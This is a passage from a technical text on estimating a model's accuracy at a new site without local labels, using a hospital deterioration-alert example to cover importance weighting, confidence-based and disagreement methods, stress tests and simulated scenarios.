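|---|---|---|---|
| Share at hospital A | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Share at hospital C | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Importance weight | 40/80 = 0.5 | 60/20 = 3 | |
| Error rate at hospital A | 5% | 35% | 11% |
| Contribution to error at C | 0.4 × 5 = 2 points | 0.6 × 35 = 21 points | 23% |

The predicted error rate at hospital C is 23%, about twice the rate at hospital A. With many inputs, nobody can count the patients in every combination, but the weights can also be calculated from the classifier that tells the hospitals apart. If the pool has equal numbers from each hospital, a patient's weight is the odds that they came from C. Here, 75% of the older patients in the pool come from C, so the odds are 3 to 1 and the weight is 3, as in the table. For younger patients the odds are 1 to 2, so the weight is 0.5.

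Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because it relies heavily on a few patients. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

Suppose hospital A has 1,000 labelled patients, 800 with a weight of 0.5 and 200 with a weight of 3. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 2,000, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,000 = 500. The 95% interval around the predicted 23% runs from about 19% to 27%.

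Weights can be much more uneven than this. If patients over 90 made up 1% of hospital A's patients and 20% of hospital C's, ten patients would represent a fifth of hospital C's patients, and the effective sample size would fall to about 215. If hospital A had no patients over 90, no weighting could make up for their absence.

Some methods keep the weights from becoming too uneven. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* describes methods that compute weights only for slices of the data that matter to the model's errors, such as the two age groups here. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) avoids estimating the ratio of distributions, a task it calls "notoriously difficult". Instead, it looks for the distribution closest to the source that matches selected statistics of the target, such as the average age, which keeps the weights as even as possible. Its estimates of target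 error were 30% to 70% better than those of earlier methods across several shifts. But it too has to assume something about how the source and target are related.

That assumption matters more than the choice of weights. If the error rate among older patients at hospital C is actually 45%, because C's doctors treat them differently, the overall rate is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 45 = 29%. The estimate stays at 23% because nothing in C's input data has changed, and the interval of 19% to 27% misses the true rate because it covers only sampling error.

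A provider can at least report how much error rates could differ between the hospitals before the conclusion would change. If the pass mark is an overall error rate of 25%, the system passes as long as the error rate among hospital C's older patients stays below 38.3%. The rate among older patients at hospital A is 35%, so the system would fail if the rate at C were a little over three points higher. Doctors who know both hospitals can judge whether such a difference is likely.

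A similar calculation works under label shift, where only the frequency of the outcome changes. The weights are then ratios of outcome rates, and the provider can infer the target's rate from how often the system raises an alert, without any outcome data from the target. If the system has a sensitivity of 80% and raises false alerts for 10% of stable patients, a deterioration rate of π gives an alert rate of q = 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π), so π = (q − 0.1) / 0.7. Hospital B, from the earlier example, has 128 alerts per 1,000 patients, so the formula gives 0.028 / 0.7 = 4%, which is the correct rate.

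### When the source outcomes are incomplete too

Importance weighting assumes that the provider knows the outcome for every source patient, but selective labels often prevent this. Suppose hospital A knows the outcome for only half of its older patients and a quarter of its younger ones. Of 1,000 patients, 100 older and 200 younger ones then have labels, and the average error among these 300 is 15%. Correcting for only one of the two problems can make the estimate worse:

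| Correction | Weight, under 65 | Weight, 65 and over | Estimated error at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 15% |
| Selective labels only | 1 / 0.25 = 4 | 1 / 0.5 = 2 | 11% |
| Covariate shift only | 0.5 | 3 | 27.5% |
| Both | 0.5 / 0.25 = 2 | 3 / 0.5 = 6 | 23% |

In June 2026 Ulichney and Coston published an estimator that handles both problems and is less sensitive to errors in the weights. It pools n patients from source and target. R is 1 for a source patient and 0 for a target patient, D is 1 if the outcome is known, and L is the model's loss on that patient. The estimate of the target risk is

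ψ̂ = (1 / nρ̂) Σ [ R·D · (ĝ(X) / π̂(X)) · (L − μ̂(X)) + (1 − R) · μ̂(X) ]

Here ρ̂ is the share of target patients in the pool, and three further quantities come from auxiliary models:

- ĝ(X) is the chance that a patient with inputs X comes from the target.
- π̂(X) is the chance that such a patient comes from the source and has a known outcome.
- μ̂(X) is the loss to expect for such a patient.

The last term predicts the loss for each patient at hospital C and averages the predictions. The term before it uses A's labelled patients to correct those predictions. Suppose the loss model predicts an error of 30% among older patients when the true figure is 35%. The average for hospital C is then 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 30 = 20%. But the error among A's 100 labelled older patients is five points higher than predicted, and each has a weight of 6, so the correction adds 100 × 6 × 0.05 / 1,000, or three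 points. The total is again 23%. If the loss model is right and the weights are wrong, the differences L − μ̂ average out to zero, so the wrong weights have little effect on the estimate. The remaining bias depends on the product of the two kinds of error, which is small if either is small. To avoid overfitting, the evaluator fits the auxiliary models on different patients from those in the sum.

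The estimator depends on four assumptions:

| Assumption | Meaning for the alert system | Can the data check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection on observables | Among A's patients with the same inputs, those with known outcomes run the same risk as the others | No |
| Covariate shift | Patients with the same inputs run the same risk at A and C | No, without outcomes from C |
| Positivity | Every kind of patient at A has some chance of a known outcome | Partly |
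| Bounded likelihood ratio | No kind of patient is common at C but almost absent at A | Partly, by comparing inputs |

Ulichney and Coston tested the method on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to US intensive care units. They trained the model on 1,095 patients from hospital 208, whose patients are about average for the database in age and ethnicity, and tested it on another 730 from the same hospital. The target sites were hospital 443 (1,829 patients, younger and more often African American), hospital 199 (2,120 patients, more often white) and hospital 283 (1,049 patients, older). The 26 inputs were real, but they simulated the outcomes so that they would know the true error. They also hid about 70% of the outcomes at hospital 208, using eight strengths of selection, with stronger selection hiding more of the older patients' outcomes. They ran 20 simulations at each strength.

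The new estimator had the least bias at all three shifted hospitals. The version that corrected only for covariate shift overestimated the error at all three, and the overestimate grew as selection became stronger. Correcting only for selective labels worked at hospital 208, where there was no shift, but not elsewhere. Using both weights without the loss model also gave significant bias. The new estimator's advantage was less clear for total error, which includes random variation as well as bias. The covariate-shift version did about as well as the new estimator at hospital 443, as did the selective-labels version at hospital 199, and the intervals at hospital 283 were too wide to tell which estimator was best.

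A further experiment used real laboratory results as outcomes, including signs of heart strain and low blood oxygen, which were recorded only if a doctor had ordered the test. For heart strain at hospitals 443 and 199, and for low oxygen at 199, the uncorrected source error was well below the new estimate. It is impossible to tell which figure was right, because untested patients have no recorded outcome. The assumption of selection on observables is also hard to believe here, because the inputs were only demographic details, admission characteristics and the type of unit, and doctors order heart tests for reasons those inputs don't include.

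Ulichney and Coston also used simulated data to violate each assumption in turn. The estimator stayed unbiased when some source patients had no chance of a label, and it did better than its rivals when the two populations overlapped little. When a hidden factor affected both testing and outcomes, or when the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, every estimator became more biased as the violation grew. The method therefore works best under violations that a provider could partly detect, and fails under the two that a provider cannot detect. Increasing the number of unlabelled target cases from 50 to 100,000 did not eliminate the bias of methods that corrected for only one problem.

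### Average thresholded confidence

Other methods use the model's confidence. If a patient has a predicted risk of 3%, the model classes the patient as stable with 97% confidence. If the model is well calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy, so the provider could estimate accuracy at C by averaging the confidence over C's patients. But models that are calibrated on source data are often badly calibrated elsewhere.

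Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which needs only a ranking of cases by confidence and one threshold:

1. Measure the error rate on labelled source cases that the model has not seen. At hospital A it is 11%.
2. Find the confidence level that 11% of A's cases fall below.
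3. Run the model on the unlabelled target cases and count how many fall below the same level. At hospital C it is 20%.
4. Take that share as the predicted error rate. The predicted accuracy at hospital C is 80%.

The method assumes that the share of cases below the threshold will still equal the error rate when the population changes, but those cases need not be the ones the model gets wrong. There is no general reason for the two figures to stay equal. For hospital C, the method predicts an error of 20% and importance weighting predicts 23%, and the provider cannot choose between them without outcomes. Both would be too low if the true figure were 29%.

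ATC often worked very well in tests. Garg and colleagues compared it with average confidence, a form of importance weighting based on the model's confidence, and disagreement between two models (described below). The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy.

| Test | ATC | Average confidence | Weighting by confidence | Two-model disagreement |
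|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected or differently styled pictures | 0.8 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Satellite images, other years and regions | 2.7 | 12.8 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| Product reviews, other reviewers | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 |
| Online comments, other demographic groups | 7.1 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 16.7 |
| Pictures of objects, kinds absent from training | 18.3 | 29.9 | 31.5 | 29.6 |

ATC was best in every row, but its error ranged from under 1 point to 18 points. The last row is the most worrying for a hospital, because a new site is quite likely to admit kinds of patients missing from the training data. Garg and colleagues also proved that the method is exact in a simple artificial problem where a misleading feature becomes more or less reliable. In the same problem, it overestimated accuracy when the cases moved closer to the boundary between the classes.

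Later evidence is less favourable. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten label-free methods could rank models correctly, using 1,444 models and 29 shifted data sets. Each method's score is a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect order, 0 is no relation and −1 is a reversed order. On small pictures with artificial blur and noise, nine of the ten methods scored above 0.7. On tumour slides from another hospital, only two did, while ATC scored 0.30 and a disagreement method scored −0.64. On chest X-rays from one subgroup of ill patients, defined by race and sex, only one method scored above 0.7, while ATC scored 0.05 and the disagreement method −0.53. A method with a negative score is worse than no information, because a hospital that used it to choose a model would tend to pick a bad one.

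Yu, Li and colleagues suspect that the methods fail because models are overconfident on certain groups. A model trained on faces in which most blond people are women will confidently misclassify blond men, so its confidence doesn't reveal these errors. The methods worked again when the researchers made subgroups from ordinary object categories, without such a misleading association.

Deng and colleagues tried to improve on estimates based on confidence alone, because under a shift a model may confidently put almost everything into one class. They added dispersity, which is how evenly the model spreads its predictions across the classes. Their preferred score, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the singular values of the matrix of predicted probabilities. It is high when predictions are both confident and varied.

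| Average over all tests | Nuclear norm | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| One model on many data sets (R² between score and true accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Many models on one data set (rank correlation) | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Many models on tumour slides from another hospital (rank correlation) | 0.77 | 0.11 |

These results are impressive, but a hospital could not easily use them. The nuclear norm is only a score, and to convert it into an accuracy, the provider has to fit a line on other shifted data sets that have labels. Deng and colleagues mostly used artificially damaged pictures for this. The score also became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one. For the alert system, this ratio is 10/90, or 0.11, at hospital A and 4/96, or 0.04, at hospital B. Most systems that look for a rare illness, default or crime would also have a ratio below 0.4.

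### Disagreement between models

Another approach trains a second model and counts how often it disagrees with the original on patients at the new site. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, state that for this to work, the second model must agree with the original where the original is right and disagree where it is wrong. The models usually agree on the cases the original gets right, since both learn from the same data. Getting them to disagree on its errors is much harder, because similar models make similar mistakes.

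Suppose the alert system is wrong about 23 of every 100 patients at hospital C. If a check model shares ten of those mistakes and agrees on all the correct cases, the two disagree on 13 patients, and the estimated accuracy is 87% instead of the true 77%. Shared mistakes always raise the estimate, which makes the system look safer than it is. They are likely here because both models would have learned from how hospital A orders tests and records outcomes.

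Chen and colleagues address this with a group of check models instead of one. The method counts a case as an error if most of the group disagree with the original model. They may disagree because they are right or because they are all wrong in different ways. The method then gives the suspected errors new provisional labels, trains a new group that tends to disagree with the original model on them, and repeats this to find more. On wildlife photographs from other cameras, one version reduced the estimation error by at least 70% compared with existing methods. But check models have little room to be wrong in different ways when there are only two possible outcomes. For example, if a patient can only be "deteriorating" or "stable", every model that misses a deterioration will answer "stable".

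*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that most label-free methods are weak because they rely only on the model under test, whose predictions the shift has already biased. Its method adds guidance from a large general-purpose model. This should reduce shared mistakes to the extent that the two models learned from different data, but neither model can account for an unusual local definition of deterioration.

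### Accuracy on the line

Across many models, accuracy on source data often predicts accuracy on target data closely. A 2021 paper by Miller and colleagues called this pattern **accuracy on the line**. To make the relation straight, researchers transform each accuracy with Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. The pattern holds if, for every model f,

|Φ⁻¹(acc_S(f)) − a · Φ⁻¹(acc_T(f))| ≤ ε

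for some slope a and a small ε. Where it holds, *Data Curation Matters* (2025) explains, one can predict a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy and the fitted line. Suppose several models with 89% accuracy at hospital A reach 77% at hospital C, and that the gap on the transformed scale is the same for all models. A new model with 92% at A should then reach about 82% at C.

Fitting the line requires target accuracies for some models, and measuring these requires labels. A provider with no labels from hospital C would have to use a line fitted at another hospital, or estimate the line for C from how often pairs of models agree.

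The pattern can also fail within a single data set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to recognise abnormal chest X-rays in four collections and tested them on a fifth. Over all 71,433 test images, the correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.86. In a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, it was −0.60, so models that did better on the source tended to do worse on most of the target. The patients for whom they did worse included those with conditions of the lining of the lungs. The correlation was also negative in subsets of tumour slides from two other hospitals, which made up about a quarter and 40% of the slides.

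The researchers found these subsets by searching for the lowest correlation, which would produce some low values by chance alone. To guard against this, they checked the result on models not used in the search, and randomly chosen subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The size of the problem also varies. In one set of sketches, the reversed subset covered only 6% of the images. Salaudeen and colleagues write in their published abstract that the positive correlation "can be" an artefact of pooling different cases, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. Even so, a hospital could buy the model with the best source score and get worse results for most of its patients. Hospital C could not use the same search to find the affected patients, because the search requires labels.

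*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) tested a related idea for provenance shift, where the link between a record's origin and its outcome changes. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia study had such a link, since X-rays from one hospital were much more likely to show the disease. Accuracy for the worst-off group in the source data did not reliably predict accuracy for the worst-off group in the target data. This result comes from only five training runs, so it is weak evidence by itself. But the strength of the link between origin and outcome in the training data predicted target performance well. This suggests that a provider can learn more from investigating how its data was assembled than from measuring source performance more precisely.

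### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues proved that these failures are unavoidable. Even with perfect knowledge of the source distribution P_S(X,Y) and the target's input distribution P_T(X), one can determine an arbitrary model's accuracy on the target if and only if one's assumptions leave a single possible P_T(Y|X), the relation between inputs and outcomes at the new site. Anyone who knew that relation could build the best possible predictor, so estimating accuracy without labels is, in general, as hard as finding the best model for the new site.

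A provider that knows P_T(Y|X) can calculate the model's accuracy directly. Without that knowledge, no estimate of accuracy is guaranteed to be right for every model. Suppose that two different relations, P₁ and P₂, both fit everything the provider knows, and that a model predicts deterioration only for patients whose risk is higher under P₁ than under P₂. The model's accuracy is higher if P₁ is true than if P₂ is true. The provider's data are the same in both cases, so any method must return the same estimate, which is wrong in at least one of them.

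It follows that every label-free method relies on some assumption about the shift, whether or not its developers state one. Garg and colleagues show that a method which is right under covariate shift must be wrong under label shift. Hospital B's alert rate illustrates this. Treat the alert as the only input, and suppose the provider knows that 128 of every 1,000 patients at hospital B trigger one:

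| Estimate for hospital B, per 1,000 patients | Assuming covariate shift | Assuming label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 81 | 40 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 47% | 25% |
| Overall error rate | 8.9% | 10.4% |

Both columns fit the alert rate exactly. Without any assumption, the data would fit every error rate from 0% to 100%. Choosing between the two columns therefore requires knowledge from outside the data, for example from doctors who know why fewer patients trigger an alert at hospital B. Covariate shift is the better description if patients arrive healthier but are just as likely to deteriorate once their readings are abnormal, while label shift is better if the same illnesses are rarer.

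### How many local labels would settle the matter

The alternative to these assumptions is to find out what happened to some of hospital C's patients. Garg and colleagues call this the straightforward approach but consider it too expensive and slow in many settings, especially where the target keeps changing. That objection is fair for a lender that must wait years for repayments, but a hospital can often have doctors review past records, and it doesn't need very many of them.

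If the true error rate at hospital C is 29%, a random sample of 100 patients measures it to within about nine percentage points at 95% confidence, 300 patients to within five, and 1,000 to within three. With 300, the interval would be about 24% to 34% and would typically exclude the 23% that importance weighting predicted. The hospital can review fewer patients by sampling mostly older ones, who are more numerous and whose outcomes are harder to predict. A sample of 170 older and 50 younger patients, weighted by their shares at C, is as precise as 300 chosen at random. The hospital must choose at random within each age group and establish the outcome for every patient it chooses, because reviewing only patients with convenient records would bring back the problem of selective labels.

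Small labelled samples also compare well with the label-free methods. At an error rate of 29%, an estimate from 100 random patients is off by 3.6 points on average, whatever the type of shift. ATC's best result in the table, an average error of 0.8 points, is about as accurate as an estimate from 2,000 labelled patients. Its worst, 18.3 points, is about as accurate as an estimate from four. A provider without labels cannot know how large the error is, so a label-free estimate is more useful for deciding where to spend effort than for passing a system. If the reweighted error at hospital C is already far above the pass mark, the provider can retrain the system or exclude the hospital before it pays for a review. The provider still has to carry out the review if the estimate is below the mark.

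Three hundred labels can show whether the overall error is closer to 23% or 29%, but not whether the system meets a sensitivity target. If 10% of C's patients deteriorate, the sample contains only 30 of them. Thirty are enough to reject a system that misses half of these patients, but showing that sensitivity is above 75% would take about 740 deteriorating patients, as it would at any other hospital.

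## Stress tests for conditions not yet observed

Sometimes a provider has no data from the new setting, not even unlabelled inputs, because, for example, a hospital has not opened yet or a new laboratory analyser has not arrived. The provider can still run stress tests, which measure how a system performs on cases that testers have altered, selected or simulated to represent that setting.

### Changing the inputs

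The simplest stress test is to alter the records of past patients and run the system on them again. Some alterations change only how staff record a fact, such as a temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius or a diagnosis under a broader code. The system should give the same answer as before, so the tester can count the patients whose result changes and doesn't need to know their outcomes. Other alterations remove information or add errors, such as blurring an X-ray, adding noise to the pulse or deleting the blood count. These may make the right answer harder to find, so the tester has to measure performance again on patients with known outcomes.

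Suppose the alert system catches 80% of deteriorating patients at hospital A, but only 60% once the tester deletes their blood counts. If a quarter of the deteriorating patients at a new hospital have no blood count, sensitivity there would be 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 60% = 75%, exactly the pass mark. This estimate assumes that patients without a count are otherwise like the rest. At a hospital that orders blood tests only when a doctor is worried, the deteriorating patients without a count are those whose decline no doctor has noticed, and the system may miss more of them for reasons besides the missing count.

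Most evidence on whether artificial changes predict real losses in performance comes from images. A common test, ImageNet-C, applies effects such as pixelation and simulated snow to ImageNet photographs at several strengths. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that robustness to artificial changes was at most a weak predictor of robustness on naturally different photographs. Training on more varied data was the only measure that helped with several natural shifts.

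*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion for software that labels every pixel of a picture. Across models, average performance under artificial corruptions correlated very strongly with performance on real driving pictures taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The paper concludes that developers do not need to photograph such conditions. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) made the same kind of comparison for each effect separately and found that the correlation with real pictures was strong for artificial snow but weak for artificial fog and changes in brightness.

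These results can both be right. Bad weather mostly degrades the picture, which artificial effects can imitate, whereas a new collection of photographs may show different objects, angles and backgrounds. But the advice to skip real pictures goes too far for a high-risk system. A correlation across models shows that models that do better on one test tend to do better on the other, but it doesn't measure how many points a provider's own system will lose. In a hospital, adding noise to pulse readings can imitate a worse sensor but not the effect of doctors treating infections sooner.

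The strength of the change also matters. *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports that model rankings changed across seven levels of altered contrast, a pattern hidden by the overall average. A provider should therefore report the result at each strength and explain which strengths are realistic, for example based on the manufacturer's stated measurement error for a wristband.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

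Stress tests can also reveal differences between models that look identical on ordinary data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good test scores that behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of a standard image network on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random elements of training. They did the same with 30 copies of a larger network that had already been trained on 300 million other images.

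| Mean accuracy (standard deviation between copies) | Standard network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavy pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Heavy change of contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

Copies that scored almost the same on ordinary photographs differed by several points on the stress tests, and their ordinary scores were a poor predictor of which would do better. The larger network was much more accurate on the stress tests, but its copies still differed from one another.

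D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, again changing only the seed. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test, and the smaller number of those images did not easily explain the difference. Two versions with nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types had clearly different calibration on the new one.

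The researchers' most relevant example for a hospital alert is a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Hospitals usually take routine blood samples in the morning and extra samples at other times from patients the staff are worried about, so the hour of a test partly reflects their concern. The researchers shifted the recorded times and then also removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell, and 15 versions of the model that had scored almost equally before differed more. When two versions differed only in their random seed, most of the decisions that changed in one were for different patients than those that changed in the other. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time of day scored just as well on the ordinary test, so removing this weakness may not reduce ordinary performance.

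A stress result therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested, not to others with the same design. A provider that retrains the alert has to repeat the stress tests, even if the ordinary score has not changed. It can also train several versions and keep the one that performs best in these tests, but it then needs new test cases to measure the final result.

### The worst group of a given size

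Instead of altering cases, a tester can search the existing ones for groups that the system handles badly, since a future hospital might have many such patients. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, measure the highest average error over any group that makes up at least a share α of the source population:

W_α = sup { E_Q[μ(Z)] : P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′ for some a ≥ α }

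Here Z stands for the characteristics that may define a group, such as age and sex, and μ(Z) is the expected loss for people with those characteristics. P is the distribution of Z in the source population, Q is its distribution in the group, and Q′ is its distribution among everyone else. "Sup" means the highest value across all permitted groups.

To find the worst group, the tester ranks everyone by expected loss and takes people from the top until the group is large enough. W_α is therefore the average of the worst tail:

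W_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(1 − t) dt

where q(1 − t) is the level of expected loss that separates the worst share t of people from the rest. Investors call this quantity the conditional value-at-risk and use it to describe how much a portfolio loses on average in its worst cases.

At hospital A, with its error rates of 35% for the fifth of patients aged 65 or over and 5% for the others, the worst group takes all the older patients first:

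| α | Worst group, per 100 patients at hospital A | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 older, 80 younger | 11% |
| 1/2 | 20 older, 30 younger | 17% |
| 1/3 | 20 older, 13.3 younger | 23% |
| 1/5 | 20 older | 35% |

Importance weighting also predicted 23% for hospital C. The two figures match because no kind of patient can be more than 1/α times as common in a group with share α as in the source, and the largest importance weight at hospital C was 3. So 23% is the upper limit for every hospital whose weights are at most 3, as long as each kind of patient has the same error rate there as at hospital A.

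One way to choose α, then, is to ask how many times more common the most difficult patients could plausibly become. Li and colleagues start instead from the smallest group the provider wants to protect. In their data on warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose is hard to set, a provider that wants to serve patients aged 50 or over of every race would set α to 5%, the share of the smallest such group. A provider that finds it hard to choose a size can set the highest error it will tolerate and find the smallest α that meets this limit, which they call α*. For the alert system, W_α is 5 + 6/α per cent when α is between 1/5 and 1, so a limit of 25% gives an α* of 0.3. The system's error therefore stays within the limit in every age-defined group that makes up at least 30% of hospital A's patients.

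The calculation becomes harder when Z includes more characteristics, because a tester can observe whether the system was right about a patient but not the patient's expected loss. Ranking hospital A's patients by their actual errors would produce a "worst 11%" with an error rate of 100%. Li and colleagues therefore train a second model to use Z to predict the loss, calculate the tail average on separate cases and correct for the second model's mistakes. On the warfarin data, they let any recorded characteristic define a group, and the loss in the worst 5% was up to six times the average.

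They also checked whether the measure helps to choose a model. Four models that classify land use in satellite images had accuracies of 59% to 61% on pictures from 2003 to 2013. One had the lowest average loss, but another, based on a network trained on 400 million captioned pictures, had the lowest worst-case loss. On pictures from 2016 to 2018, this second model was the most accurate, with 56% overall and 38% in Africa, while the others reached at most 53% and 33%. The result is useful, but it rests on four models, and researchers already had reason to think that model was robust.

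Performance is still hard to estimate for small groups. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) reports imprecise estimates for them and notes that some groups are harder to predict than others. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) found that synthetic test data gave more accurate estimates of subgroup performance than the real test data did. A generator might improve the estimate for patients over 90 if the data include ten of them, but it has no examples to learn from if the data include none.

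### Varying a named cause

The worst group may be one that no hospital could have, for example a mixture of extreme ages, rare illnesses and missing tests. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, avoid many such groups by letting only a named part of the data change. The tester divides the variables into fixed ones (F), changeable ones (M) and the rest (V):

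P(F, M, V) = P(F) · P(M | F) · P(V | M, F)

The method lets only P(M | F), the distribution of M given F, change. If M is whether a doctor orders a blood test and F is the patient's age and disease, the method finds the group of a given size on which the model performs worst, while keeping ages and diseases as common as before. This separates a change in doctors' habits from a change in patients.

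The researchers applied this to a sepsis model at a hospital where doctors ordered a laboratory test for 11% of emergency patients, compared with 23% at a second hospital in the same network with similar patients. When the worst group included 39% of the first hospital's patients, its testing rate was also 23%, and the model was about as accurate in this group as at the second hospital. This is only one pair of hospitals, and accuracy is a weak measure when 2.1% of patients have sepsis. Li and colleagues also dispute the proof behind the estimator and argue that the estimator does not remove bias as intended.

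The stress test still helped identify the cause. In smaller groups, where the model performed worse, the link between having sepsis and getting the medical test was weaker, so the provider can warn hospitals that test widely instead of selectively. Subbaswamy and colleagues also ran qSOFA, a simple bedside score, on the same groups, and the model did better at every group size. Such a comparison helps show whether the model is bad or the patients are hard for any method to assess.

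Naming the cause does not rule out every absurd case. In a simulation by Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. The worst 20% group then consists of healthy patients who all had the test and sick patients who all went without it. No hospital works like that. Thams and colleagues instead describe the change with a number δ and limit its size:

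P_δ(test | age, disease) = σ(η(age, disease) + δ)

Here η is the current log-odds of a test (the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of a test and the chance of no test), and σ converts log-odds back into a probability. With δ = 1, doctors test 50% of healthy patients and 88% of sick ones, which is plausible. The tester reweights the existing patients to match each δ, or uses a faster approximation, and looks for the highest loss within the limit. In the simulation, reducing testing did more harm than increasing it.

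People who know the field have to set the limit. The difference between testing 11% and 23% of patients is about 0.9 in log-odds, so a limit of 1 would cover a difference like the one between the two sepsis hospitals. Thams and colleagues warn that the method can create false confidence if the changes testers specify leave out important real ones.

### RISED, a packaged set of tests

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *RISED*, a framework from May 2026, combine several of these ideas in free software. It has five dimensions, each with default thresholds:

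- **Reliability:** on average, fewer than 5% of decisions flip when testers alter inputs in ways that should not matter.
- **Inclusivity:** the AUROCs of the best and worst groups of people differ by at most 0.05.
- **Sensitivity**, which here does not mean the share of cases found: at most 10% of decisions flip when the decision threshold moves from 0.5 to any point between 0.1 and 0.9.
- **Equity:** scores have a correlation of at least 0.70 with a separate measure of need. A low value prompts an investigation but does not block use.
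- **Deployability:** the system processes a batch of cases within half a second, and its explanations are consistent.

For the first three dimensions, the system passes if the whole 95% confidence interval is on the right side of the threshold and fails if the whole interval is on the wrong side. Otherwise, the verdict is "inconclusive". The researchers tried the framework on seven health data sets, one of them synthetic, and three data sets on credit or income.

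| Prediction | AUROC | Flips from altered inputs | AUROC gap between groups | Flips from moving the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission, diabetes patients | 0.636 | 0.04% (pass) | 0.262 (fail) | 49.1% (fail) |
| Heart disease, 2024 US survey | 0.836 | 1.1% (pass) | 0.328 (fail) | 22.5% (fail) |
| Diabetes, US survey with blood tests | 0.964 | 2.7% (pass) | 0.075 (inconclusive) | 9.8% (inconclusive) |
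| Income, US census data | 0.890 | 1.2% (pass) | 0.108 (fail) | 33.9% (fail) |

Bellibatlu and colleagues emphasize the readmission model most, but its AUROC of 0.636 would have worried a buyer anyway. The heart disease and income models are better examples of problems that a good aggregate score doesn't show. The gap for heart disease was still 0.221 after the researchers excluded groups with fewer than 30 people. On the income data, the model selected one racial group at 12% of the rate of another, while the minimum under a common US rule of thumb for hiring is 80%.

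The other two columns deserve less weight. A decision changes under a new threshold only when the person's predicted risk lies between the old threshold and the new one. A good model of heart disease should give many people a risk between 10% and 50%, so it can fail this test. The reliability result depends on which alterations are tested, as the researchers acknowledge. Their demonstration used random noise and small changes to age, and they advise users to add the coding changes they expect in practice. The test cases also came from random splits of each data set, so a pass is weak evidence that a model will work at a new site.

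### Simulated scenarios

A new setting can also involve events that never occur in the source data. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that emergency department records cannot show how a model will perform in intensive care, where different events occur. Developers of automated vehicles can simulate such events because physics describes the movement of cars fairly well. Road testing alone would also be impractical. US roads have slightly more than one death per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it is no more deadly than human drivers.

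Engineers take scenarios from crash reports, recorded traffic and experts' lists, and describe each by a few quantities that they can vary. When another car cuts in, these include its distance and the closing speed. UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane-keeping sets a pass mark for this scenario. If the other car's sideways movement was visible for long enough, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to impact, in seconds, is more than

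v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. The formula allows 0.35 seconds to react and then assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the system must cope with any car that cuts in more than about 11.8 metres ahead.

Combinations of conditions are harder to cover. If six conditions, such as rain, light and traffic density, each have five values, there are 15,625 combinations. A set of 25 well-chosen scenarios can include every pair of values from different conditions. But any three conditions have 125 combinations, and 25 scenarios can include at most a fifth of them, so the tests will probably miss a failure that occurs only when rain, low sun and a white lorry are present together. Testers can run many more scenarios and concentrate on dangerous ones, but they then need real traffic data to estimate risk from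 the results. If close cut-ins happen once every 10,000 kilometres and the simulated car crashes in one of every 1,000 cut-ins, the estimate is one such crash every 10 million kilometres. Any error in the cut-in frequency changes the estimated crash rate by the same proportion.

The simulator must also be tested, so engineers repeat some scenarios on a track and compare braking, distances and sensor detections with the simulated results. EU rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to show that their simulation tools are credible. Even if the simulator agrees with all 20 of 20 track tests, it could still disagree in up to 14% of similar scenarios, at 95% confidence. The most dangerous scenarios are also the hardest to repeat on a track, so the simulator may be least well tested in the scenarios where the provider most relies on it. No simulator of hospital patients is nearly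 as well founded as the physics of braking.

### Conditions that nobody thought of

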